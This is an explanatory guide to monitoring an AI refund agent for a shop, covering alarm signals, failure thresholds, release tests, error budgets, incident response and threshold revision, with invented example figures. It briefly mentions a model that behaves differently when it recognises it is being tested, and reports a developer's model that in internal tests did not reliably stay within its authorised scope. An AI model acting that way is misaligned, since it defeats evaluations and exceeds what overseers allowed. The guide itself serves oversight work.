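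### When to raise an alarm and when to label more

A signal justifies an alarm if it is itself evidence of failure. The shop has such evidence if the agent does clearly worse on the reference set, for which the shop already has the answers, if the logs show a refund without an identity check, or if stray Thai characters appear in English replies. Most label-free signals show only that something is different, and they mainly help staff decide where to look.

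| Signal | What it justifies |
|---|---|
| Clearly lower accuracy on the reference set | An alarm |
| A forbidden action in the logs | An alarm |
| A high PSI or a shift in embeddings | Labelling sessions from the groups that grew or changed |
| Lower estimated accuracy from confidence scores | Labelling a fresh random sample |
| A change in the agent's habits, such as fewer order look-ups | Labelling sessions that show the new habit |
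| A change in the provider's model | Rerunning the reference set the same day |
| An unusual rise in complaints | Reading the complaints and labelling similar sessions |

The shop can make its input tests sensitive because a false alarm leads only to some extra labelling. If each alarm halted refunds instead, every harmless change to the website that set one off would hold up customers' money. Naveed and colleagues list better validation of such indirect signals among the improvements monitoring needs.

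The shop should keep labelling its weekly random sample even when there is no sign of drift, since only labels can reveal a change in the correct answers. It can find such changes sooner by also labelling relevant sessions whenever it changes its own rules. For example, on the day it extends the returns period to 60 days, staff can read 50 sessions about items returned after 31 to 60 days. If the agent refuses all of these returns, staff will know about the problem that afternoon, probably long before the weekly chart raises an alarm.

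## Setting thresholds

A fall in accuracy from 92% to 91% may be real but still acceptable. To decide whether it is acceptable, the shop needs a tolerance limit. It can base the limit on the harm it is prepared to accept, how well people or an earlier system did the same work, or what the best available systems achieve. All the shop's figures below are invented.

### Starting from tolerated harm

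The expected harm depends on how often failures happen and how bad they are:

expected harm per month = failure rate × sessions per month × average harm per failure

Suppose the shop will accept at most five refunds a month paid to strangers. With 500,000 sessions a month, the limit is 1 in 100,000 sessions. For wrong refunds, it accepts a rate of 0.5%, or 2,500 a month.

If a wrong refund costs $12 on average and a payment to a stranger costs $400, the two limits allow monthly losses of $30,000 from wrong refunds and $2,000 from payments to strangers. The shop is much stricter about payments to strangers because money is only part of the harm, and the real customer never agreed to take that risk.

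The agent already breaks this limit, since it paid 12 strangers in an ordinary month. This method can therefore rule out using a system, however well it compares with the alternatives.

The shop also has to define "at most five a month". If the limit applies to the long-run average, an agent with a true rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 sessions meets it, but pays more than five strangers in about 38% of months. To stay at five or fewer in 95% of months, the agent can average only 2.6 a month, or about 1 in 190,000 sessions.

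If traffic doubles, a limit of 1 in 100,000 allows ten payments to strangers a month instead of five. Each customer's risk stays the same, but twice as many people are harmed. The shop should decide in advance whether to hold the rate or the count constant as traffic grows.

The average harm is the weakest part of the calculation. It is often a guess, and the people guessing are rarely the ones who suffer the harm.

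### Comparing with staff or an earlier system

The shop's staff used to issue refunds themselves, so the shop could require the agent to do at least as well as they did. This threshold is easy to explain and doesn't require putting a price on harm, but it assumes the staff's failure rate was acceptable.

The comparison is fair only if the agent and the staff did similar work and the shop counted their errors in the same way. If staff handle the sessions that the agent hands over, their cases are harder. If the shop learned of staff errors only through complaints but checks random samples of the agent's work, it will underestimate the staff's error rate.

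An agent with the same error rate as staff can still do more harm. If both made wrong refunds in 0.8% of sessions, staff handling 200,000 sessions a month would make 1,600 wrong refunds, while the agent would make 4,000 in its 500,000 sessions. A fault in the agent can also affect every similar session until someone notices, whereas one person's mistakes tend to be scattered.

Small declines can add up when each version of the agent is compared with the previous one. If the shop allows the wrong-refund rate to rise by 0.1 percentage points with each new version, five updates could raise it from 0.4% to 0.9%. Comparing every version with the original baseline prevents this.

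When people check a system's work, the comparison should include them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the most demanding form of human oversight as one in which people and the system together do better than either alone. It also warns that overseers can miss errors and introduce new ones. If managers approve the agent's larger refunds, the shop should measure the errors that remain after approval and compare them with the errors staff make when working alone.

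### Comparing with the best available systems

The explanatory preamble to the EU's AI Act links accuracy and robustness to a system's intended purpose and to "the generally acknowledged state of the art" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 74*). A threshold based on the state of the art tightens as technology improves and keeps an operator from settling for a poor system when a better one exists.

The best available system may still not be good enough. If the best agent on the market made wrong refunds in 1% of sessions, a limit based on it would be twice what the shop tolerates. Published results also come from other tasks and software, so the shop would have to run rival agents on its own cases.

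Suppose the shop tries all three methods for wrong refunds:

| Basis | Limit for wrong refunds |
|---|---|
| Tolerated harm | 0.5% |
| The staff's past record | 0.8% |
| The best rival agent on the shop's cases | 0.3% |

The outer limit should depend on how much harm is tolerable, because comparing the system with the staff or the rival cannot show that a rate is acceptable. The staff's record would not justify raising the limit to 0.8%. The rival's 0.3% is a reason to lower it, unless the disadvantages of switching would outweigh the benefit of fewer errors.

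### A separate limit for severe failures

The shop ends up with three limits, and the agent has to meet all of them.

| Kind of failure | Highest accepted rate | Equivalent per month |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 10% | 50,000 |
| Wrong refund | 0.5% | 2,500 |
| Refund paid to a stranger | 0.001% | 5 |

A single weighted score would let the agent make up for extra severe failures by making fewer moderate ones. With Rabanser and colleagues' weights of 0.5 for a wrong refund and 1 for a payment to a stranger, the last two limits allow 2,500 × 0.5 + 5 × 1 = 1,255 points. An agent that makes 2,000 wrong refunds and pays 255 strangers also scores 1,255, so it passes with 51 times as many severe failures as the limit allows.

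Raising the weight makes this exchange harder but doesn't prevent it. If each payment to a stranger has a weight of 100, the limits allow 1,750 points. An agent with 1,500 wrong refunds and ten payments to strangers would score exactly 1,750.

Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a hard constraint. The AI Act has a comparable rule for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable for each hazard and for the system overall (amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

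### Choosing an alarm limit

An alarm limit close to the baseline catches a fall in accuracy sooner but produces more false alarms. The shop can choose a limit by estimating how much harm a late alarm and a false alarm would each do.

The weekly chart is based on 200 labelled sessions and has a baseline accuracy of 92%. This example assumes that accuracy falls to 89% once a year, each failed session costs $4, and a false alarm costs $3,000 to investigate. The fall adds about 3,460 failed sessions a week, so each week it goes unnoticed costs about $14,000.

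| Failures that trigger the alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average wait to detect the fall | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 12 weeks | 1.9 weeks | $38,500 |
| 24 | 33 weeks | 2.8 weeks | $43,500 |
| 26 | 2 years | 4.7 weeks | $67,000 |
| 28 | 7 years | 9.1 weeks | $127,000 |

The usual limit of three standard deviations, 28 failures here, costs the most. If each false alarm led the shop to suspend refunds, at a cost of $15,000, the cheapest limit would be 24 failures.

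The calculation changes when the shop tracks many indicators. With 20 independent indicators, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm every week, the chance of at least one in a given week is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

That comes to about ten false alarms a year. If the indicators are correlated, perhaps because they use the same sampled sessions, the yearly total stays the same but several alarms tend to go off together. If all 20 had the 22-failure limit's 8% weekly chance of a false alarm, staff would face at least one in 81% of weeks and might stop taking alarms seriously.

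A second sample can reduce false alarms without slowing detection much. When 200 sessions contain 22 or more failures, staff label another 200 from the same week and raise the alarm only if the second sample also contains at least 22. The weekly chance of a false alarm drops to 0.08², or about 0.6%, and the average wait to detect the fall is 3.5 weeks, both better than with a single sample and a limit of 26. While accuracy stays at 92%, the extra labelling averages 16 sessions a week.

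Moving the threshold won't fix a poor signal. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning system that missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of admissions. If one admission in 14 involved sepsis, only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had it. A lower threshold would have caught more patients with sepsis but also raised more alerts for patients without it.

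### Deciding whether to release

Suppose a new version of the agent makes four wrong refunds in 1,000 representative test sessions. The estimated rate is 0.4%, which is under the 0.5% limit, but the exact 95% interval runs from 0.11% to 1.0%, so the true rate could easily be above the limit.

A release rule that uses only the estimate also gives a team in a hurry good reason to keep its test small. An agent with a true rate of 1%, twice the limit, has a 37% chance of making no wrong refunds in 100 sessions and so passing.

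The shop should instead release a version only if the upper end of the interval is below the limit. With a one-sided 95% bound, the kind behind the rule of three, a version whose true rate is 0.5% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing. The allowed number of failures then depends on the size of the test:

| Test sessions | Most wrong refunds allowed | Observed rate at that point |
|---|---|---|
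| 600 | 0 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 4 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 38 | 0.38% |

This rule sometimes holds back good versions. A version with a true rate of 0.25%, half the limit, passes a test of 1,000 sessions only 29% of the time, but a test of 10,000 more than 99% of the time. A team that believes in its new version therefore has a reason to test it in more sessions.

The rule is hard to apply to payments to strangers, because showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests without a failure. The shop could first release the version to 5% of its traffic, which is 25,000 sessions a month. Even if the rate were ten times the limit, the agent would pay only 2.5 strangers a month on average. But a month with no such payments would only support a rate below 12 in 100,000, so the shop would need other evidence before a full release, such as proof that the payment system itself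 blocks any refund without a completed identity check.

### Limits from aviation and industrial safety

Some older fields set numerical limits. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Aviation engineers accept higher rates for less serious failures, such as about one per 100,000 flight hours for those classed as major.

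IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety functions, such as a control that closes a valve when pressure gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels, and uses different units for functions needed at most once a year and those in frequent or constant use.

| Level | Chance of dangerous failure when a rarely needed function is called on | Dangerous failures per hour in frequent or constant use |
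|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Rabanser and colleagues describe level 4 as a failure probability below 1 in 100,000, but that figure is the lower limit of the level's band for rarely needed functions.

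Borrowing these numbers for AI can be misleading, because the level a limit appears to meet depends on whether failures are counted per session or per hour. The shop's limit of 1 in 100,000 sessions looks like level 4. But the agent works around the clock, and the same limit allows five payments to strangers a month, or about one every 146 hours. That is nearly 700 times the highest hourly rate allowed at level 1.

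The numbers also depend on evidence that is hard to get for AI. They mainly cover random hardware faults, which engineers can estimate from component data and guard against with spare parts. For software, IEC 61508 and the aviation standard DO-178C mostly prescribe how carefully developers must design and check it.

Backup components help most when they fail independently. If two sensors each fail independently once in 1,000 uses, both fail together once in a million. Two copies of a language model, however, are likely to misread the same messages. If the first copy misreads one message in 1,000 and the second repeats 20% of its mistakes, both fail together on one message in 5,000.

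Setting a limit for a whole function does transfer. Suppose the refund agent tries to pay a stranger once in 1,000 sessions, and a conventional check in the payment system stops 99% of those attempts whatever the agent does. Together they meet the limit of 1 in 100,000, which the agent alone would miss by a factor of 100. The shop would still have to verify the 99% figure, especially against fraudsters who supply convincing identity details.

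### What laws and standards require

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name, to set thresholds, but it doesn't specify the values. The refund agent would probably fall outside these rules, since the Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. The requirements on monitoring and incidents are in *Article 72* and *Article 73*, which the European Commission publishes online through its AI Act Service Desk.

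| Article | What the provider must do | Numbers in the article |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose | None |
| 15 | Achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and robustness, and declare the accuracy in the instructions | None |
| 72 | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime | None |
| 73 | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days |

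Article 73 normally allows up to 15 days to report an incident after the provider or the organisation using the system learns of it. The deadline is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A single incident triggers the duty to report, however many sessions the system has handled safely.

Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe circumstances that could affect the declared accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. Buyers can check the system against this information, but a provider can make its declaration easy to meet by choosing a low accuracy figure, unless a regulator decides that the level isn't "appropriate".

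These accuracy requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026) to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the requirements apply from 2 August 2028. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the changes. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

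The postponement covers Articles 9, 13 and 15 but does not mention the chapter that contains Articles 72 and 73. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats both articles as applicable since 2 August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products. It is unclear what the two articles require in practice, because the rules that define a high-risk system are also postponed, and under Article 72 providers must monitor compliance with requirements that are not yet in force.

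Official guidance may give providers more detail. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* reports that the Commission no longer has to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans, but must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. The Commission published draft guidance on incident reporting on 26 September 2025 (A&O Shearman, *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, 2025).

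NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework also leaves organisations to set their own risk tolerance. It calls for them to demonstrate that a system's remaining risk stays within that tolerance.

UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, asks developers for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold that tests one claim in that argument. The developer chooses the indicators and thresholds. For the refund agent, the claim might be that it never pays before confirming the customer's identity, and a single payment before confirmation would disprove it.

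Standards for managing AI take a similar approach. Organisations can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001 for how they manage AI, but the certificate does not guarantee any particular failure rate. Under a framework that Kandikatla and Radeljić propose, which builds on that standard, organisations define performance indicators, risk tolerances and alert thresholds at the start of a project, but the framework includes no suggested values. European standards bodies have been developing more detailed standards to support the AI Act.

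No single accuracy figure could suit both tumour detection and exam marking, so there is good reason to leave the number open. But an outsider may then only be able to check whether a provider has met a limit it chose for itself. If providers published their reasoning for the limit, including the harm it allows, others could challenge that choice.

### Gaming the target

When a bonus or a release depends on a number, people have a reason to improve the number without improving the system. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Volkswagen, for example, fitted diesel cars with software that ran the full emission controls only during official tests. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported much higher emissions on the road.

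The shop's indicators would be easier to manipulate, because developers could tune the agent to familiar stress tests and reviewers could lower the count of unanticipated behaviour by reading fewer sessions. This is a serious objection to relying on targets. But without limits agreed in advance, the shop would have to judge a bad month after seeing the results, when the pressure to accept them is greatest.

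Hidden tests make it harder for developers to tune a system to the test, because they can't see the cases, but repeated attempts weaken this protection. If a bad version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a team that submits ten such versions, each to a fresh test, has about a 40% chance of at least one passing. Whoever sets the threshold can limit the number of attempts or require a stronger result after each failure.

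Rotating the stress tests can reveal that developers have already tuned the agent to the old ones. Suppose the agent fails 10 of 500 old tests and 30 of 500 new ones. The difference of 4 percentage points has a 95% margin of error of about 2.4 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the new tests may be harder. The shop can check by running both sets on a version of the agent built before developers had seen either set.

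Another safeguard is to pair each indicator with one that would get worse if someone took the obvious shortcut.

| Indicator | Shortcut | Paired indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Hand difficult sessions to staff | Share of sessions handed over |
| Unanticipated behaviour | Review fewer sessions | Number of sessions reviewed |
| Payments to strangers | Refuse every customer who seems slightly suspicious | Honest customers refused |

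Pairing works only for shortcuts that someone has foreseen. Outside evaluators may find others, and they have less to gain from a good result, unless the provider pays them and could easily replace them.

A model that recognises when it is being tested can distort a result even if nobody on the team intends to cheat. Hidden test cases and outside evaluators don't prevent this. The shop can look for it by comparing test results with failures in randomly sampled live sessions.

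The shop can also give its staff less reason to manipulate the numbers by responding to a crossed alarm limit only with more labelling. If staff lose their bonuses when a limit is crossed, they may start classifying doubtful sessions as correct.

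## Responding to a breach and revising the thresholds

An alarm is useful only if people have already agreed who will act on it and what they may switch off. Naveed and colleagues found that monitoring tools mostly automate watching and reporting, while people still do much of the investigating and responding.

Suppose the shop releases a new version of the refund agent on the first of the month. After three days and 50,000 sessions, staff label a random sample of 500 and find ten wrong refunds, a rate of 2%, which is four times the shop's limit of 0.5%. The shop now has to check the measurement, estimate the severity, restrict the agent or restore the old version, find the cause, retest and record what happened. The shop's figures are again invented.

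### From the alarm to the repair

To check the measurement, a second person relabels the ten sessions without seeing the first verdicts, and staff confirm that the reviewers applied the current returns policy. The check has to be short because, if the alarm is real, the agent makes about 333 wrong refunds a day at $12 each, which costs about $4,000. A few hours of checking are still worthwhile, since suspending refunds because of a false alarm costs $15,000. If the ten sessions had been payments to strangers, the shop would need to block refunds before checking.

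The severity estimate should allow for sampling error. Ten failures in 500 sessions give an exact 95% interval of about 1.0% to 3.7%, so the agent has probably made between 480 and 1,800 wrong refunds. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, recommend recording how widespread, frequent, long-lasting and severe the harm is. The shop also needs to know which errors it can reverse. It can pay an underpaid customer the difference, but it may never recover an overpayment.

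Pan and colleagues want the response to become stronger as the severity increases. This table applies their five responses to the shop.

| Response | What the shop might do |
|---|---|
| Extra logging | Store the policy text that the agent consulted for each refund |
| Pause | Hold each refund for an hour while a monitor checks it |
| Human confirmation | Have a manager approve every refund above $50 |
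| Block | Let the agent answer questions but not issue refunds |
| Isolation | Disconnect the agent from customers and the payment system |

Rolling back to the old version is often the fastest repair, but it works only if the new version caused the problem. If the agent is wrong because the returns policy changed, the old version will be wrong too. If a shop rents its model, the provider may also have withdrawn the old one. Naveed and colleagues list other corrective actions, including repairing data, changing settings, retraining the model and restricting what the system can do.

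To find the cause, staff can run the ten sessions through both versions. Suppose the old version handles all ten correctly. In eight of them, the customer had paid partly with a gift card, and the new version counts the gift-card amount twice. Pan and colleagues sort failures into four levels: technical components, the loop in which an agent acts and checks its work, the agent's conduct, and the surrounding network and governance. One incident can span several levels. Here the model misread a field, the agent didn't compare the refund with the order total, and nobody had required a gift-card test before release. If the shop corrects only the misread field, the next misreading will also get through.

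A retest should cover the ten sessions, new gift-card cases and the full set of stress tests, since a repair can break something else. Suppose staff label another 500 live sessions after the repair and find two wrong refunds. If the rate had not changed, a split at least as uneven as ten and two would occur about 4% of the time, so the repair probably helped. But two failures in 500 are compatible with a rate of about 1.3%, so the shop has not yet shown that the agent meets its limit. The shop also can't treat every improvement after an alarm as proof that a repair worked, because when chance alone sets off an alarm, the next week will usually look better even if nobody repairs anything.

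The record should let someone compare failure rates before and after each repair. Pan and colleagues recommend a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system. In this long-established engineering practice, staff log each failure with its cause and the repair. Pan and colleagues would also count retraining or a change of policy as a repair. Sidhu and colleagues add a time-stamped history of changes to the model, its safeguards and its access to tools.

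The dates in an incident report also need definitions. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the "end date" in the European Commission's draft incident form could mean the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. The shop might restore the old version on the 4th and repay the last customer on the 19th. On Sidhu and colleagues' own form, reporters give the date when the system returned to normal and mark each date as known, estimated or unknown.

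People outside the monitoring team also need a way to start this process. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

### Error budgets

Software companies often decide in advance how much failure they will accept over a period and what they will do when they reach that amount. Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a chapter of its workbook on running reliable services, calls this amount an error budget. An SLO, or service level objective, is a target such as 99.9% of requests succeeding. The budget is the remainder:

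error budget = (1 − target success rate) × number of events

A service with that target and 3 million requests in four weeks can have 3,000 errors. An outage that causes 1,500 uses half the budget.

For the refund agent, a limit of 0.5% on 500,000 sessions gives a budget of 2,500 wrong refunds a month. The new version used about 1,000 of these in three days. Google Cloud's *Alerting on budget burn rate* uses "burn rate" for the speed at which a service consumes its budget. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts the whole period. The new version's burn rate is 2% / 0.5% = 4, so at that pace it would use up a 30-day budget in 30 / 4 = 7.5 days.

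The 7.5-day figure is uncertain because the shop estimates wrong refunds from a sample, whereas a web server logs its own errors. Given the interval of 1.0% to 3.7%, the budget could run out between about day 4 and day 16.

Google's *Alerting on SLOs* explains why an alarm should depend on how much of the budget a fault uses, not on how long it lasts. In its example, an alert goes off only after errors have continued for ten minutes. A service that fails completely for five minutes out of every ten never triggers the alert, although each failure uses almost 12% of the 30-day budget. If the shop waited for three bad days in a row, it could likewise miss a fault that appeared every other day.

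The budget period also matters, because calendar months can split a cluster of errors across two budgets. Suppose the agent makes 2,400 wrong refunds in the last week of September and another 2,400 in the first week of October. Each month stays within its budget, though 4,800 customers got the wrong amount in a fortnight. Google generally recommends a rolling four-week window, which would count both weeks together and always contain the same number of weekends.

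Google warns that unless an organisation commits to using the budget for decisions, the target is only another KPI. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) provides a template, written for a mobile game. If the service has exceeded its budget over the past four weeks, the team halts all releases except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must write a review with at least one top-priority action to address the root cause. A senior executive settles disputes about the calculation. For the shop, 20% of the budget would be 500 wrong refunds, and the gift-card fault has probably caused more than that.

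Thurgood says the policy is meant to let a team set aside new features and work on reliability, not to punish it. He estimates that changes cause roughly 70% of outages at Google, which makes a freeze on changes a sensible default. A freeze would be the wrong response if the agent were failing because nobody had updated it for a new returns policy, so the shop should exempt repairs. The shop also can't freeze changes its model provider makes.

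Error budgets suit frequent, moderate failures better than severe ones. The shop tolerates at most five payments to strangers a month, but each one should lead to an investigation, even if some of the budget remains. At its usual rate of 12 such payments a month, the agent would also exhaust the budget by about day 12, so under a policy like Thurgood's the shop would be in a freeze most of the time.

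### When to reopen a threshold

A team that keeps missing its target will be tempted to change it. The shop therefore needs to decide beforehand which events justify a review. The table covers the tolerance limit and the alarm limit separately.

| Event | Tolerance limit | Alarm limit |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | Keep | Recalculate once the model has passed its release tests |
| A new tool, such as one for changing delivery addresses | Review, because a mistake may do more harm | Recalculate |
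| New users, such as customers in Mexico | Review, because the harm may differ | Set a separate baseline |
| A new kind of failure, such as split refunds | Set a limit for it | Start tracking it |
| Better measurement | Keep the accepted harm the same | Recalculate |
| A missed target | Keep | Keep |

Better measurement is the hardest of these to handle fairly. Suppose the shop has counted wrong refunds from complaints, which reveal only half of them. It then switches to random review, and the measured rate rises from 0.4% to 0.8%. If the shop based its 0.5% limit on how much harm it will accept, the limit stays the same and the agent was in breach all along. But if the shop copied the limit from its staff's record, and had also counted staff errors from complaints, it should correct the staff's figure as well.

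Google's guidance suggests loosening a target that a service has missed if customers are highly satisfied. This makes sense for a target meant to represent customer satisfaction, since happy customers are evidence that it was stricter than they needed. It doesn't make sense for the refund agent, because a customer who receives $60 for a $40 kettle may be delighted, and someone whose refund went to a stranger may not have answered the survey. A missed target can prompt the shop to look for evidence that the limit was wrong, but the miss itself is not such evidence. The shop can test a proposed change by asking whether it would make the same change if the agent had just met the target.

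Google also recommends that, while a team improves a product, it track a stricter "aspirational" target without acting on it. The shop could do this if it hoped to cut wrong refunds from 0.5% to 0.3%. It should not relabel its limit on payments to strangers as aspirational just because the agent currently exceeds it, since the shop considers anything over that limit unacceptable.

Fixed review dates help to prevent a single bad month from prompting a revision. Google suggests monthly reviews at first, then quarterly or less often. It recommends that the document name its authors and approvers and explain the reasoning behind each number. It also suggests testing a proposed target on past data. If the shop wants to lower its weekly alarm limit from 26 failures to 24, it can count how many of last year's real problems the new limit would have caught and how many extra false alarms it would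 have raised.

Sidhu and colleagues similarly recommend recalibrating detection thresholds, statistical baselines and alert triggers at set intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and after model updates, changes to safety filters or significant shifts in the data. They advise organisations to log and validate each decision. Organisations should also document how many false alarms and missed problems they will tolerate, so that staff do not raise an alarm limit simply because they are tired of alerts. Sidhu and colleagues describe their proposed guidelines as a starting point.

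Regular recalibration can hide a slow decline. Suppose the agent's accuracy falls by one point each quarter and the shop resets its baseline to the latest figure every time. Each new figure is then only one point below the baseline, so the chart may never raise an alarm, though accuracy drops from 92% to 84% in two years. If the shop labels enough sessions, it would detect the problem in the third quarter, when accuracy falls below the unchanged tolerance limit of 90%.

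### How small concessions add up

Updates can cause the same slide. If the shop accepts any new version that is at most one point less accurate than its predecessor, ten updates can take the agent from 92% to 82% without breaking the rule. A shop that tries to prevent any decline has a milder version of the problem, because separate samples of 1,000 sessions will usually not reveal a one-point loss.

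Drug researchers call this bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software. They accepted an update if it improved either sensitivity or specificity and lowered the other by no more than five points.

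In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated with each update. Every two successive updates therefore made both measures worse, although each update looked like a reasonable trade on its own. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for a while, then alternately declined and recovered. The table gives the sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

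| Approval rule | Steady decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the last approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Compare with the original version | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Compare with every approved version | 0.778 | 0.799 |
| Never update | 0.788 | 0.697 |

A fixed baseline stopped the decline in the first simulation. In the second, the original version was poor, so the fixed baseline let the software lose much of its improvement. Comparing each candidate with every approved version worked well in both. For the shop, suppose an update raises accuracy from 92% to 95% and the next four candidates score 94%, 93%, 92% and 91%. With a one-point allowance, all four pass when compared with the original baseline, but only the 94% candidate passes when compared with every approved version.

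The stricter rule also limits how many bad updates are likely to be approved by chance, which slows down good updates. In a simulation where each proposed version was much better than the one in use, the stricter rule gave an average sensitivity of 0.753 over the whole run, against 0.771 for comparing with the last approved version. That loss seems small given the protection against a slow decline, but these are simulations with only 50 runs each.

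Feng and colleagues mostly assumed that the patients and the data stayed the same. When they changed which version was better from one period to the next, the strict rule did worse than never updating, with an average sensitivity of 0.687 compared with 0.712 for never updating. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), acknowledges that the earlier protection depends on stable data. The shop should therefore run the old and new versions on the same recent sessions instead of comparing this month's score with the 92% it measured a year ago. If the provider has withdrawn the original model, the shop can at least compare the new version's answers on the reference set with the original's saved answers.

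### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) historically approved medical software only if its algorithm was "locked", meaning it did not change after approval. Every update needed its own review, even if it only retrained the model on data from more patients. In 2019, the agency proposed that manufacturers describe their planned changes, and how they would keep the device safe, before the first approval. Feng and colleagues noted that the proposal did not specify a design for the approval rule.

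The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers devices that use AI. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, such a plan should describe the intended modifications, set out how they will be developed, validated and introduced, and assess their impact. Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) explains that once the FDA has authorised a device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new application for each. The guidance also sets out when a change still needs a new application.

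The refund agent is not a medical device, but the shop could write a similar plan.

| Change | What the plan requires |
|---|---|
| A newer version of the same model | At most four wrong refunds in 2,000 test sessions, and accuracy no more than one point below any approved version on the same cases |
| A change to the returns period | Correct decisions in 50 sessions about the affected items |
| Permission to issue larger refunds | A full review, because the plan does not cover it |

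The main advantage is that a team cannot relax the pass mark for a version it has spent months building. However, the plan depends on a sound comparison rule. A rule that allowed each version to be one point worse than the last would authorise the slide from 92% to 82% in advance. The plan also cannot control changes that the shop doesn't make, such as a new type of fraud, so monitoring has to continue between updates.

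For software that changes often, Feng and colleagues suggest combining automatic approval with a thorough expert review every couple of years. The review could catch losses the automatic rule missed.

### Two developers' decisions in 2026

Companies that develop the most capable models also set limits for themselves. Sidhu and colleagues examined the published safety frameworks of 11 developers and found that about half described a dedicated incident response process. One developer's framework, Magic's, provides for delaying or pausing development when risks pass a set threshold. Two decisions in 2026 tested how firmly larger developers keep to such limits.

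According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Such a failure is a direct reason to stop a release, comparable to the shop finding that a new agent sometimes issues refunds without permission. However, OpenAI ran the tests and judged the results itself, so outsiders cannot easily tell how close the model came to passing or what score it would need for a later release.

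Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links safeguards to what the company's models can do, took effect in February 2026. It dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) gives the motive in its title, and Transformer, a publication on AI policy, titled its account *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

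The new condition removes the pause when competition is closest, which is also when a company has most reason to accept weak safeguards. The argument for the change is that the public may be no safer if a careful developer pauses alone while less careful rivals continue. But a rival's progress makes a pause more expensive without making an unsafe model less harmful. By the standard suggested for the refund agent, a rival's progress would not justify a looser tolerance limit, just as the shop could not accept more payments to strangers because another shop had released a faster agent.

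OpenAI's decision to delay one release does not commit it to hold back the next model that fails such a test. Anthropic rewrote a commitment about future development, but it did so in a numbered, published policy, so outsiders can at least compare the old commitment with the new one.
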